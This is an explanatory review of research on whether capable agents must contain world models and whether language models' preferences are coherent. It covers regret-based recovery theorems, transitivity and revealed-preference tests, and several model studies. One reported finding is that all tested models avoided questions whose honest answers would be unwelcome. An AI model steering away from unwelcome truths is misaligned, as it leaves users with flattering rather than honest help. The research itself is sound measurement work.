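Berg and Kaiser compared stages of training in the language model OLMo-2-32B. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) reports their finding that the base model's choices hardly depended on hidden valence, roughly an unstated goodness or badness. The dependence emerged during direct preference optimisation, a fine-tuning method that trains the model on pairs of better and worse responses. The fine-tuning drew on a representation of valence that the model already had from its initial training on text.

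Developers can also train for consistency directly. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* describes methods that train a model to behave the same way across prompts that differ only in an irrelevant cue. These methods penalize some inconsistencies that ordinary reward training would not, but only for the kinds of cue that developers think to vary.

The OLMo result suggests how preference fine-tuning could produce coherence beyond the choices it trains on. If many choices came to depend on one internal signal of value, that signal could work like the scores in the six-fruit example, as long as it stayed stable enough across contexts. Berg and Kaiser's finding is about what the choices depend on, so it is only indirect evidence that they became more transitive.

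## Does competence require an internal model of the world?

If a policy does well on a wide enough range of multi-step goals, we can work out from its choices how its environment responds to actions. Recent theorems prove this from performance alone, without assuming that the policy has coherent preferences. They don't show that the policy keeps this information in one place or plans with it.

Researchers use "world model" loosely to refer to predictors of what happens next, learned simulators, and models that generate future observations and actions together (Zhu, 2026, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*). In most of the theorems below, a world model is only a set of estimated transition probabilities, which are the chances that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state.

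### What the theorem assumes

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent in an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The transition probabilities never change, the agent can get from any state to any other, and it always sees which state it is in. The agent receives a goal as an input and always responds to the same goal and history with the same action.

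The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. More complex goals chain these together or offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might succeed either by carrying out a series of repairs or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest chain.

The agent must be competent at every goal up to some depth $n$, in the sense that

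$$P(\text{success}\mid\pi)\ \ge\ (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'}P(\text{success}\mid\pi').$$

Here $\delta$ limits the agent's regret, its shortfall as a fraction of the best achievable performance. If the best possible policy would achieve a goal 80% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.1, the agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time. Richens and colleagues assume competence rather than axioms of rational preference because they think current agents violate those axioms.

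### Recovering one probability

Suppose a robot can push a stiff door, which opens with probability 0.35 on each push and then closes again. A tester who doesn't know this probability asks the robot to press either a red or a blue button and then push the door 20 times. The robot succeeds if it presses red and the door opens at most $k$ times, or if it presses blue and the door opens more than $k$ times. The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so only its choice of button matters.

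| $k$ | At most $k$ openings (red) | More than $k$ openings (blue) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 75% |
| 6 | 42% | 58% |
| 7 | 60% | 40% |
| 8 | 76% | 24% |

The tester raises $k$ until the robot switches from blue to red. An optimal robot switches at 7, which gives an estimate of $7/20=0.35$. The exact match is a coincidence, since the estimate moves in steps of 0.05. The published algorithm also subtracts a half from $k$ before dividing by 20, which gives 0.325. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole transition model.

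A robot with some regret can press the worse button only when the two chances are close enough. If $\delta$ is 0.2, the worse chance must be at least 80% of the better one. No row of the table meets that condition, so the robot still switches at 7. If $\delta$ is 0.4, the robot may press either button at 6 and 7. It might therefore switch at 6, 7 or 8, which would give an estimate of 0.30, 0.35 or 0.40.

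If $p$ is the true probability and $\hat p$ is the tester's estimate, the general guarantee is

$$|\hat p-p|\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2}{1-\delta}\cdot\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n-1}}.$$

A goal with 20 pushes has depth 41, because each push adds two sub-goals (push the door, get the required result) and the button adds one. With $\delta=0.4$, the formula gives a maximum error of 0.14. Four times as many pushes would halve this to 0.07. Even if an agent succeeded only a tenth as often as the best policy, it would reveal the probability to within about 0.03 if it could maintain that rate for goals with 2,000 pushes.

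The formula gives no useful limit at depth 1, and Richens and colleagues prove that no other procedure would do better for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Such an agent needs to know which action is best for each target, but not how likely any action is to work. For example, if all actions had the same effects, every choice would be optimal whatever the probabilities were.

### Agents with uneven abilities

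Real agents are good at some goals and bad at others. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that this is unavoidable for a deterministic policy that sees only the current state and the goal. Unless such a policy is optimal, it can't maintain any $\delta$ below 1 as goals get deeper. One way it can fail is that small shortfalls multiply. If the shortfalls are independent, an agent that does 90% as well as possible on one sub-goal does only 35% as well as possible on ten in a row. So we can't keep extracting a more accurate model from such an agent by giving it ever deeper goals.

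Lu and colleagues therefore assess one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition. A web agent might be right about what happens when it logs in but wrong about pages it never needs. Their guarantee has one error term that shrinks with depth and another, roughly proportional to $\delta$, that doesn't. Their algorithm needs a transition's true probability to certify it, so the method can check an agent against a known environment but can't certify its findings in an unknown one.

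Richens and colleagues trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities. With the deepest goals, its average error was 0.155 for agents with the least experience and 0.031 for those with the most.

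However, these agents planned with an explicit model learned from the data. The procedure had no access to that model, so the experiment is a fair test of whether the procedure can recover it, but it is not evidence that agents trained without an explicit model acquire one.

### Randomising agents and hidden states

Many trained policies choose actions probabilistically. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to these policies when $\delta$ is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin to choose the button succeeds half the time whatever $k$ is, as long as it then does the pushing. Its regret never exceeds one half, yet we can't learn anything about the door from its choices.

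Below that limit, randomising makes the estimate less precise. With $\delta=0.2$, the deterministic robot had to switch at $k=7$. A randomising robot with the same $\delta$ has to favour blue up to $k=5$ and red from $k=8$, but it can favour either colour at $k=6$ and $k=7$.

Cifuentes also drops the assumption that the agent can see which state it is in. The theorem still holds even if every state looks the same. After pressing a button, the agent can wander at random, and since it has no deadline, it will eventually make its 20 pushes. The goals refer to the true states, so the agent can succeed without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred only to its observations, an agent in this environment could be optimal without any information about the transition probabilities.

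This makes the theorem less surprising, because the goals in the proof are close to direct questions about a probability. Cifuentes shows that simpler questions are enough. Suppose an optimal robot must choose between an opening on the next push and a run of failures. It prefers two failures in a row (a 42% chance) to one opening (35%), but prefers one opening to three failures in a row (27%). These two choices alone place the probability of an opening between about 0.32 and 0.38.

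### Low average regret

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) requires low average regret over a family of tasks instead of competence at every goal. When the agent can see the state, this is enough to recover the transition probabilities approximately, on average, even if the agent randomises. When the agent can't see the state, Nayebi uses bets on future observations, such as whether the agent will see a green light after turning left twice.

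Suppose the green light has an 80% chance of appearing, and the agent bets against it with probability $w$. The agent wins with probability $0.8(1-w)+0.2w=0.8-0.6w$, so its regret is $0.6w/0.8=0.75w$. If its regret is at most 0.05, it bets against the green light at most 7% of the time. An agent with low average regret must therefore bet on the likelier outcome for most events whose probabilities are far from 50%.

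But such bets don't reveal the probabilities, since an agent should bet on the light whether its chance is 60% or 90%. Nayebi solves this by offering the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used lotteries in a similar way to measure utilities, but here the unknown quantity is a probability. With ten lotteries, at 5%, 15%, and so on up to 95%, an agent without regret would choose a 62% event over six of them, which gives an estimate of 0.6. The typical error (the root mean square) is at most 0.05 for such an agent, but this limit rises to 0.15 if the agent's average regret is just 0.01.

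Another of Nayebi's theorems concerns memory. Suppose an agent passes a red or a green sign and then enters an identical corridor. After the red sign, the left door is open 90% of the time, and after the green sign, 10% of the time. An agent whose memory is the same after either sign has to bet the same way. If it always bets on the left door, its regret is 0 after red and 0.89 after green, which averages 0.44 when the signs are equally common. Tossing a coin also gives 0.44. An agent with average regret below 0.44 must therefore be in different internal states after the two signs.

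Nayebi suggests using the lottery method on frontier agents, since a tester can apply it to any history and any event without assuming much about the environment. The original procedure would be hard to use on a language model that books travel, because the websites it visits change and nobody can list their states or set the model goals for every transition. Even with the lottery method, the model might take a probability from its prompt rather than from what it learned in training, and a tester couldn't tell which from its bets alone.

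### The contrast with representation theorems

Classical representation theorems assume that an agent's preferences are coherent, not that it is competent at a task. The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if it assigned probabilities to events and utilities to outcomes, and maximised expected utility. On Savage's account, someone who would rather win £10 if it rains than if a fair coin lands heads acts as if the chance of rain is more than one half.

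She could satisfy Savage's axioms and still be wrong about the weather. A robot could also satisfy them while acting as if the door opened on 90% of pushes. At $k=12$ it would press the blue button and then succeed only 0.6% of the time, so it would exceed any reasonable regret limit. Richens and colleagues add that it may be possible to fit a utility function and a world model even to a policy that acts at random, which didn't have to learn anything.

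The recovery procedure can also measure subjective probabilities. If we require the robot to do nearly as well as possible according to its own model, instead of in the real environment, the procedure returns that model and gives an answer near 0.9. This needs weaker assumptions about consistency than Savage's, but it assumes that the robot has a model.

### What "contain" can mean

Suppose we replace the robot's choice of button with a table of 21 entries, one for each $k$ from 0 to 20. The first seven entries are blue and the other 14 are red. A tester who counts the blue entries still gets $7/20=0.35$. But no entry is a probability, and changing the entry for $k=12$ doesn't affect the others. By Davies's standard, this is mere conformity. The theorem applies equally to this policy and to one that stores 0.35 and calculates with it.

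The theorem of Richens and colleagues therefore shows that a tester can recover information about the environment from an agent's behaviour. The results of Cifuentes and of Lu and colleagues show the same, as does Nayebi's lottery method. Because the weights determine the behaviour, they also contain this information in a thin sense, but no part of the network has to represent the probability. Richens and colleagues infer that a capable agent's activations must encode a world model, because the policy is a function of them. But the activations during one query only have to determine one button press, and the tester works out the probability from many queries.

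Broadly capable systems plausibly must share mechanisms between goals, because a table for every possible goal would be too large for any network. But this is a further argument about limited capacity, and the proof itself uses only about $n$ goals for each transition.

Nayebi's memory theorem shows that the agent's internal state differs between certain histories. But that state could still be a complete recording of the past. A language model with the whole conversation in its context window can distinguish the red sign from the green one without predicting anything about the door.

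Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) also published the work under the title *General agents need world models*. The word "need" could mislead readers into thinking that agents must plan with the model, which Richens and colleagues explicitly say they have not shown. An agent may not even have a separate model to plan with. The discussion of *clarifying the agent like structure problem* raises the possibility that an agent's code mixes working out the state of the world with working out what to do. Finding out whether it does requires looking inside the network.

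### Means without preferences

Much of means-ends coherence follows from the competence assumption alone. Suppose the agent in a maze with a locked exit is assigned the goal of leaving, the key is the only way out, and the best policy always escapes. If $\delta$ is 0.1, the agent escapes, and therefore fetches the key, in at least 90% of runs. It reliably takes the necessary means, whether or not it has anything we should call an intention or a belief.

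The recovered model helps us interpret an agent's failures. An agent that walks past the key may be treating the door as unlocked. If its choices between other goals show that it treats the door as locked, we can set that explanation aside. The check isn't conclusive, because poor planning can distort those choices too. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may therefore underestimate what an agent knows.

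An agent can also be competent in one environment without knowing all of its causal relationships. Suppose a light is on exactly when a door is open. The transition probabilities don't determine whether the light opens the door or the door switches on the light, and an agent can achieve its goals without knowing which. It may need to know once someone disconnects the light. *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* explains an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which shows that if an agent keeps its regret low across many such changes to the environment, a tester can reconstruct the causal structure from its responses.

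The theorems don't show that an agent's preferences are coherent, because the tester supplies the goals. They leave open what the agent would choose if it weren't given a goal. An agent could navigate any maze on request and still, when a customer asks which kettle it prefers, choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Such a cycle counts as a failure of competence in the exploitation argument, but not in the theorems.

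Even when an agent has a single assigned goal, a regret limit allows it to choose cyclically among the ways of reaching that goal. Suppose three routes to the exit succeed 50%, 48% and 46% of the time, and $\delta$ is 0.1. The worst route does 92% as well as the best, which is within the limit, so the agent may take either route in any pair it is offered. It can choose the 50% route over the 48% one, the 48% one over the 46% one, and the 46% one over the 50% one.

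## Do language models have coherent preferences?

Language models' choices are much more consistent than random choices, and more capable models tend to choose in cycles (A over B, B over C, but C over A) less often. But stricter tests reveal inconsistencies in nearly every model, including some that random noise around a single ranking can't explain. A model may look coherent when it chooses between investments and still contradict itself about jokes, moral dilemmas or slightly altered versions of one option.

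### Counting cycles

The simplest test of transitivity asks a model to choose between every pair from a set of options and counts the cycles. Three options make three pairs, so there are eight possible patterns of answers. Six of these are rankings and two are cycles (A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse). A model that chose at random from each pair would therefore produce cycles in 25% of triples, which is the baseline for judging an observed rate of, for example, 5%.

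Coin tosses are much less likely to produce a complete ranking of a larger set. Six options contain 20 triples, and coin tosses would produce cycles in five of them on average. Only 720 of the 32,768 possible answer patterns contain no cycle.

Some testers look only at triples where the model picked A over B and B over C, and check whether it also picks A over C. Random choices would pass this test half the time, so the baseline is 50% instead of the 75% for all triples.

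Position bias can distort the count of cyclic triples. Many models favour whichever option comes first, or whichever comes second. If a model always picks the first option and the tester randomises the order, its choices will be random and about a quarter of its triples will be cyclic. The same model will produce a perfectly consistent ranking if the tester always lists the options alphabetically, with apples above bananas and bananas above chocolate. Testers can deal with this by asking about each pair in both orders and combining the answers.

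### Scores with noise

Most models answer probabilistically, so an occasional cycle may just be bad luck. Testers often allow for this by fitting a random-utility model. It assigns each option a score and assumes that the language model adds a random amount to each score and picks the higher total. In the Bradley–Terry version, the probability of picking option $i$ over option $j$ is

$$p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}},$$

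where $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$ are the two scores. Thurstone's version is similar but uses normally distributed noise.

Suppose apples score 2, bananas 1 and chocolate 0. The model picks apples over bananas 73% of the time, bananas over chocolate 73% of the time, and apples over chocolate 88% of the time. If we ask each question once, we see a cycle about 13% of the time, even though the scores never change. If we double all the scores, the choices become more decisive and cycles appear only about 3% of the time. So when cycles become rarer, the model may have become more decisive without its underlying ranking becoming any more consistent.

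The better that fitted scores predict a model's choices, the stronger the evidence that its preferences are coherent. Having fitted scores isn't evidence by itself, because we can fit scores to any set of choices, including cyclic ones. Suppose a model picks apples over bananas, bananas over chocolate, and chocolate over apples, each two thirds of the time. The best fit gives all three foods the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

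Strong stochastic transitivity is a check on whether noise could explain the failures. It requires that

$$p_{ik}\ \ge\ \max(p_{ij},\,p_{jk})\quad\text{whenever } p_{ij}\ge\tfrac12 \text{ and } p_{jk}\ge\tfrac12.$$

If a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it must pick A over C at least 80% of the time. A rate of 60% would violate this condition, even though A would still beat C and there would be no cycle. The condition holds because A's lead over C in score is the sum of A's lead over B and B's lead over C. It is therefore at least as large as either, and a larger lead means a higher probability. This is true for any noise distribution, as long as the noise is independent and identically distributed across options.

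### Afriat's test on budget choices

A model can also divide a budget between goods at given prices. Its answer then tells us how it compares the chosen basket with every other basket it could have afforded. Suppose a shopping model spends £10 on each of two occasions:

| Purchase | Apples cost | Bananas cost | Basket bought | Cost of the other basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1 | £2 | 2 apples, 4 bananas | £8 |
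| 2 | £2 | £1 | 4 apples, 2 bananas | £8 |

On the first occasion, the model could have bought the second basket and spent the remaining £2 on more fruit. If more fruit is always better, choosing the first basket reveals that the model prefers it. On the second occasion, the model could have bought the first basket with £2 to spare, so choosing the second reveals the opposite preference. No utility function that always increases with more fruit fits both purchases.

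The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference forbids such reversals, including those that run through a chain of several purchases. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of budget choices satisfies the axiom if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function makes every choice optimal. Without the assumption that more is better, a function that gives every basket the same utility would rationalise any purchases, so no purchases could fail the test.

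The test also needs budgets that allow comparisons. If the model had bought 4 apples and 3 bananas on the first occasion, and 3 apples and 4 bananas on the second, each basket would have cost £11 at the other occasion's prices. The model would pass because it could not have afforded either basket when it bought the other.

Economists measure the size of a violation with the critical cost efficiency index. They count a comparison only if the alternative basket costs no more than some fraction of what the buyer spent, and lower that fraction until the violations disappear. In the table, each alternative costs 80% of the budget, so the index is 0.8. A buyer with no violations has an index of 1.

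### Turning the theorems into penalties

The economist Isaiah Andrews proposes using theorems like Afriat's to evaluate and train AI systems. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that "if and only if" theorems capture everything that a standard of rationality implies for a given set of choices. If a model passes Afriat's test, no other test on the same data can show that it violates utility maximisation. The tester can invent the choice problems and doesn't need a set of correct answers to compare with the model's.

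Andrews defines three penalties, each meant to be zero when behaviour can be rationalised. One concerns stated probabilities. Another, for budget choices, is 1 minus the efficiency index, or 0.2 in the fruit example. This penalty can miss a violation, because the index can still equal 1 if an alternative basket costs exactly the whole budget. Andrews proves that drawing the prices at random from a continuous range almost certainly avoids such ties, provided the model always spends its whole budget and decides each purchase separately.

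The remaining penalty concerns bets, which depend on both beliefs and preferences. Suppose a rain ticket pays £1 if it rains tomorrow and a dry ticket pays £1 if it doesn't. With £3, and rain tickets at 60p and dry tickets at 30p, a model buys 4 rain tickets and 2 dry ones. With £30 and the prices reversed, it buys 20 rain tickets and 40 dry ones. These purchases pass Afriat's test because the model couldn't have afforded the second set of tickets with £3 at the original prices.

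The two purchases still don't fit any single belief about rain if the model is risk-averse or risk-neutral. Buying more of the ticket that costs twice as much makes sense only if the model assigns that ticket's outcome at least twice the probability of the other. The first purchase therefore implies that rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather, and the second implies that dry weather is at least twice as likely as rain. Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published a test in 2015 that detects such conflicts, and Andrews adapts it into a penalty. He knows of no study that has applied this kind of test to language models.

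His paper is a proposal and reports no new experiments. The earlier results it cites for Afriat's test come from GPT-3.5, whose average efficiency index exceeded 0.997 in choices about risk, time, social preferences and food. Those problems involved only two goods and relatively few budgets. A model can also get a perfect score by always spending half its budget on each good, whatever the goods are, because it then behaves as if it were maximising the product of the two quantities.

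### Do cycles become rarer as models improve?

The best-known claim about language models' preferences comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025), which reported that a utility function could represent them and that their coherence increased with scale. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs drawn from 510 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty, and fitted scores to the choices, assuming normally distributed noise.

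Those models only stated preferences about outcomes that their answers wouldn't bring about. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, models had to do the tasks they chose. In one experiment, 20 models from ten developers were each given 900 pairs of questions and chose one from each pair to answer. Most questions came from Quora, and others imitated the topics that models write about when told to write anything they like. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

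Cycles were rarer in models that scored higher on a general capability index. The correlation was −0.67, so a straight-line fit accounts for about 45% of the variation between models. More capable models also had stronger preferences, meaning that their fitted probabilities were further from 50%. Stronger preferences produce fewer cycles even when the ranking stays the same, so they may partly explain why more capable models had fewer cycles.

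Position bias also explains some of it. In another experiment, the models chose between work tasks from various occupations, and Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by odds of 257 to 1. Excluding the models with the largest position biases weakened the correlation for the Quora questions to −0.60 across 14 models. The rank correlation was only −0.43, which could easily have arisen by chance. For the work tasks, the correlation across the remaining 13 models was −0.25, also well within what chance could produce.

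The researchers prefer the unfiltered results because a cycle is incoherent whether it comes from position bias or from conflicting values. That is reasonable if the concern is exploitation, since a trader could choose the order of the options. But we can't tell from the unfiltered results whether more capable models have more orderly preferences about the tasks themselves. The six most capable models in the sample all reason before answering at least some of the time, and reasoning models had smaller position biases on average, so the effect of capability is hard to separate from the effect of written reasoning.

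The models shared some preferences, regardless of how consistent each model's choices were. All 20 avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. The effect was equivalent to choosing such a question over an otherwise similar one about 14% of the time. The models' preference rankings of the ten question categories were also similar, with a median correlation of 0.79 between pairs of models.

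### High transitivity with severe position bias

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested 12 models that answered without reasoning first. Each model chose between two investment portfolios by replying "A" or "B". The prompt gave each portfolio's expected return and the standard deviation of its return, a measure of risk. Perfect performance on each test scores 1:

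| Model | Transitivity | Equal treatment of identical portfolios | Odds unaffected by a worse third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.763 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.957 | 0.014 | 0.644 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |

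The other five models (Qwen 3 14B, Ministral 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite) scored between 0.983 and 1.000 on transitivity. The paper's text gives a minimum of 0.957, which conflicts with its figure for Claude 4.5 Haiku. The test covers only triples where two choices imply a third, so choosing at random would score 0.5.

When both portfolios were identical, GPT-4o picked the one in the same position more than 99% of the time. It could still score perfectly on transitivity because Buchanan and Foster presented each pair in both orders and averaged out the effect of position. They point out that position bias does no harm when the portfolios are identical. But if a model slightly prefers one of two similar funds, a seller might reverse its choice by listing the other in the favoured position.

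The last column shows the effect of adding a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than either of the first two. If each portfolio had a fixed score, this would not change the odds between the original two. Gemma 4 31B's result of 0.122 is what a model would get if the odds changed about fifteenfold, for example from 50:50 to 94:6. Tests that offer only pairs can't detect this, because a model can rank pairs consistently and still weigh two options differently when a worse one is added.

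One reason for the high transitivity is that two numbers describe each portfolio completely. Buchanan and Foster fitted the formula

$$V=\mu-\beta\,(\sigma^2+\mu^2),$$

where $\mu$ is the expected return, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, and a higher $\beta$ means more aversion to risk. In the seven models whose internal scores they could read directly, the formula explained between 89% and 98% of the variation in how strongly the model favoured one portfolio over the other.

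All 12 models were risk-averse, but to different degrees. For example, with Qwen 3 8B's $\beta$ of 0.0031, a safe portfolio with a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation is worth about 4.6, and a risky one with a 12% return and a 40% standard deviation is worth about 6.6. With Ministral 3 8B's $\beta$ of 0.0114, the same portfolios are worth about 3.6 and −7.9. So Qwen would choose the risky portfolio and Ministral the safe one, although each model is consistent with its own formula.

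### Violations that noise can't explain

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) gave seven models four comparison tasks, each with 50 items: which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice, which of two US cities was larger, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. The models were DeepSeek-R1 14B, GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B, OLMo 3 7B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Qwen 3.6 35B.

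They asked about every pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four wordings, then measured how far the answers fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. Even a model with a perfect underlying ranking would fall somewhat short in a finite sample, so they simulated 1,000 sets of answers from a single ranking with noise. The real shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones in nearly every case. They remained larger within a single wording and order, so position bias and changes of wording can't fully explain them.

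The excess varied widely. It was 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, too small to matter in practice, but 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on moral dilemmas, where the average triple fell about nine percentage points further short than noise would produce. The simulation relies on an approximation that works best when the items' scores are close together, so the small excesses are less convincing than the large ones.

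In one example, GPT-OSS 20B's preferences formed a cycle. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several rankings, each transitive, and follow different ones on different occasions. Averaging its answers could then produce a cycle, as it did with the three groups of authors. In economics, drawing a whole ranking at random before each choice also counts as random utility. So their test rules out only the version of random utility with one score per option and independent, identically distributed noise.

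To check this explanation, they fitted a mixture of up to five rankings to each model's answers and used it to predict the model's choices on pairs left out of the fitting. The mixture usually predicted at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives. On the moral dilemmas, the effective number of rankings was about 1.9 for Gemma 3 12B and 3.9 for GPT-OSS 20B. The estimate for DeepSeek-R1 14B was 4.9, but the method became less reliable in simulations with five rankings.

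Multiple rankings can't explain every violation. Gemma 4 31B's answers to the moral dilemmas violated strong stochastic transitivity by 0.033 more than expected from noise, yet the mixture model found only one ranking in them. The same was true of OLMo 3 7B's answers on half-lives, where the excess was 0.077. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise correlated across items could be the cause, and their method can't separate such noise from multiple rankings. They suggest looking for independent evidence of the rankings in models' activations or written reasoning.

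A model can also produce several rankings without having several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked 50 cities by population and placed Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. The model seems to be confused about Denver, which isn't a conflict of values. Similar confusion about what a joke means could produce inconsistent judgements of how funny it is.

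### Slightly better versions of an option

A model's ranking of 50 fixed items might be a poor guide to how it would rank a 51st. *Incoherent Values?* therefore altered some of Mazeika's outcomes and checked whether the models' preferences changed accordingly. The researchers built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement, ordered from least to most desirable. For example, a ladder might run from a nature reserve that barely protects a rare bird to one that secures its survival.

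They compared every version with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. If a model prefers the reserve to a new sports stadium, it should prefer a better reserve at least as often. A model passes for a given ladder and comparison statement if its rate of choosing the ladder's statement never falls as the statement improves. These are some of the results with reasoning switched off:

| Model | Picks the better version when comparing two directly | Rate never falls | Clear upward trend |
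|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 76.0% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.9% | 60.0% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 98.4% | 54.1% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.0% | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 95.8% | 25.3% | 86.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Base | not reported | 10.1% | 87.4% |

Opus 4.6 with reasoning on had the highest pass rate of the 16 configurations, at 80.1%. The researchers also tested Nemotron-3-Super 120B, Mistral Small, Ministral 3B and the later-trained version of GLM-4.5.

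GPT-5.4 almost always picked the better of two versions of a statement when they appeared side by side. But in 59% of cases, at least one improvement to a statement made the model less likely to choose it over something else. The pass rate didn't rise steadily with size in the GPT-5.4 family. Mini did better than the full-sized model whether reasoning was on or off. But smaller models are often trained on the outputs of larger ones, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

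A failure here is usually less serious than a cycle. If the model chooses the reserve over the stadium 50% of the time but a better reserve only 48% of the time, it fails the test for that pair. The headline pass rates don't allow for chance dips, unlike the comparison with simulated answers in Chawla and colleagues' study. A statement's position on its ladder did help to predict choices that the researchers had held back, so the improvements affected the models' choices even where the order was imperfect.

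The test can also be too generous. A model that always chooses the reserve over the stadium, however good the reserve is, has a rate of 100% at all seven steps and passes. Opus 4.6's rates were notably flat, and it showed a clear upward trend less often than any other model in the table, so some of its high pass rate may reflect a lack of response to the improvements. Opus 4.6 also wrote the ladders, which could have favoured it, although human reviewers and GPT-5.5 checked them. GLM-4.5 Base's low pass rate, on the other hand, may be partly due to the method, because the researchers scored the model from its output probabilities, where even a tiny dip can count as a reversal.

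Pass rates depended heavily on the subject. With reasoning off, they averaged 68% for statements about life and species, but 38% for personal freedom and 40% for religion. People disagree a lot about freedom and religion, so this is roughly what we would expect if models picked up conflicting views from their training text.

### Preferences in dollars

Some AI systems ask a language model how much a user would pay for various things, fit a utility function to the answers, and act on it. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether any single utility function could reproduce such answers. They gave six language models a description of a user's preferences and asked them about flights, apartments and hotels.

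One kind of question asked for the most the user would pay for an item. The other named two offers with listed prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them.

Suppose the model estimates that the user would pay up to $200 for hotel X and $260 for hotel Y. The listed prices are $150 and $180, so she would be $50 better off with X and $80 better off with Y. The price of Y would have to rise by $30 to make her indifferent between them. If the model estimates $10 instead, its answers conflict by $20.

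Ford and colleagues also compared direct answers about two options with the sum of answers that link them through other options. If hotel Z is $45 better than X, and Y is $15 worse than Z, then Y should be $30 better than X. In a third test, they looked for the set of dollar values that best fit all the answers at once. In the example with X and Y, the best values are about $206.67 and $253.33, which miss each of the three answers by about $6.67. Averaging many repeated answers removes the random part of such errors but leaves the systematic conflicts.

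The six models showed large, persistent conflicts, especially between answers to the two kinds of question. A model could rank every hotel perfectly and still fail, because a ranking shows which hotel is better but not by how many dollars.

The test assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the user no matter what she buys. This is reasonable for small purchases but less so for apartments, where a high rent leaves less money for everything else. The path test and the comparison between kinds of question both rely on this assumption, so some conflicts might reflect a more complicated but sensible view of money. The questions also ask about an imagined user's preferences, so the answers are evidence about how a model values things on someone's behalf, not about what it would choose for itself.

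### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from the options they ask models to compare. In one study, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.968 for transitivity on portfolios described by two numbers. In another, Chawla and colleagues needed about three rankings to describe the same model's preferences among jokes. A single formula can rank every portfolio. But a joke can be clever, silly or offensive, and a model may weigh these qualities differently from one comparison to the next.

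The studies also count different things as violations. Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time, B over C 80% of the time, and A over C 60% of the time. Buchanan and Foster would count this triple as consistent because the model picks A over C more often than not. Chawla and colleagues would count a shortfall of 20 percentage points, the gap between 80% and 60%. *AI Revealed Preferences* counts cycles in the choices the model actually made. If asked each question once, this model would produce a cycle about 26% of the time, slightly more than the 25% expected from coin tosses, even though its majority choices rank A first, B second and C third.

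*AI Revealed Preferences* counts position bias against a model, while the portfolio test of transitivity averages it out. Both choices are reasonable, because the bias affects a customer who sees one answer to one prompt, but it has to be removed to find out whether the model has a stable view of the options.

The studies also differ in how far a ranking must extend beyond the choices used to fit it. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to choices among a fixed list of outcomes. The mixture test requires predictions about new pairs of familiar items. The ladders introduce new versions of the items, and the dollar audit introduces a new way of asking. A utility function fitted to one kind of choice can fail on the next, much as a reward function that rewards whatever a policy does can't predict how the policy will behave in a new corridor. It is a separate question whether the fitted preferences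 predict what a model does when it acts as an agent.

In every test that forces a choice between two options, a model that must answer "A" or "B" can't say that it has no preference. Buchanan and Foster report a completeness score, but it measures how much probability the model puts on the permitted answers. To find a preferential gap, a tester could check whether a model that splits evenly between an egg and an album still does so when the egg comes with a dollar. The ladders come close to this check, but a rate that stays flat near 50% counts as a pass, so the pass rates don't distinguish gaps from well-ordered preferences.

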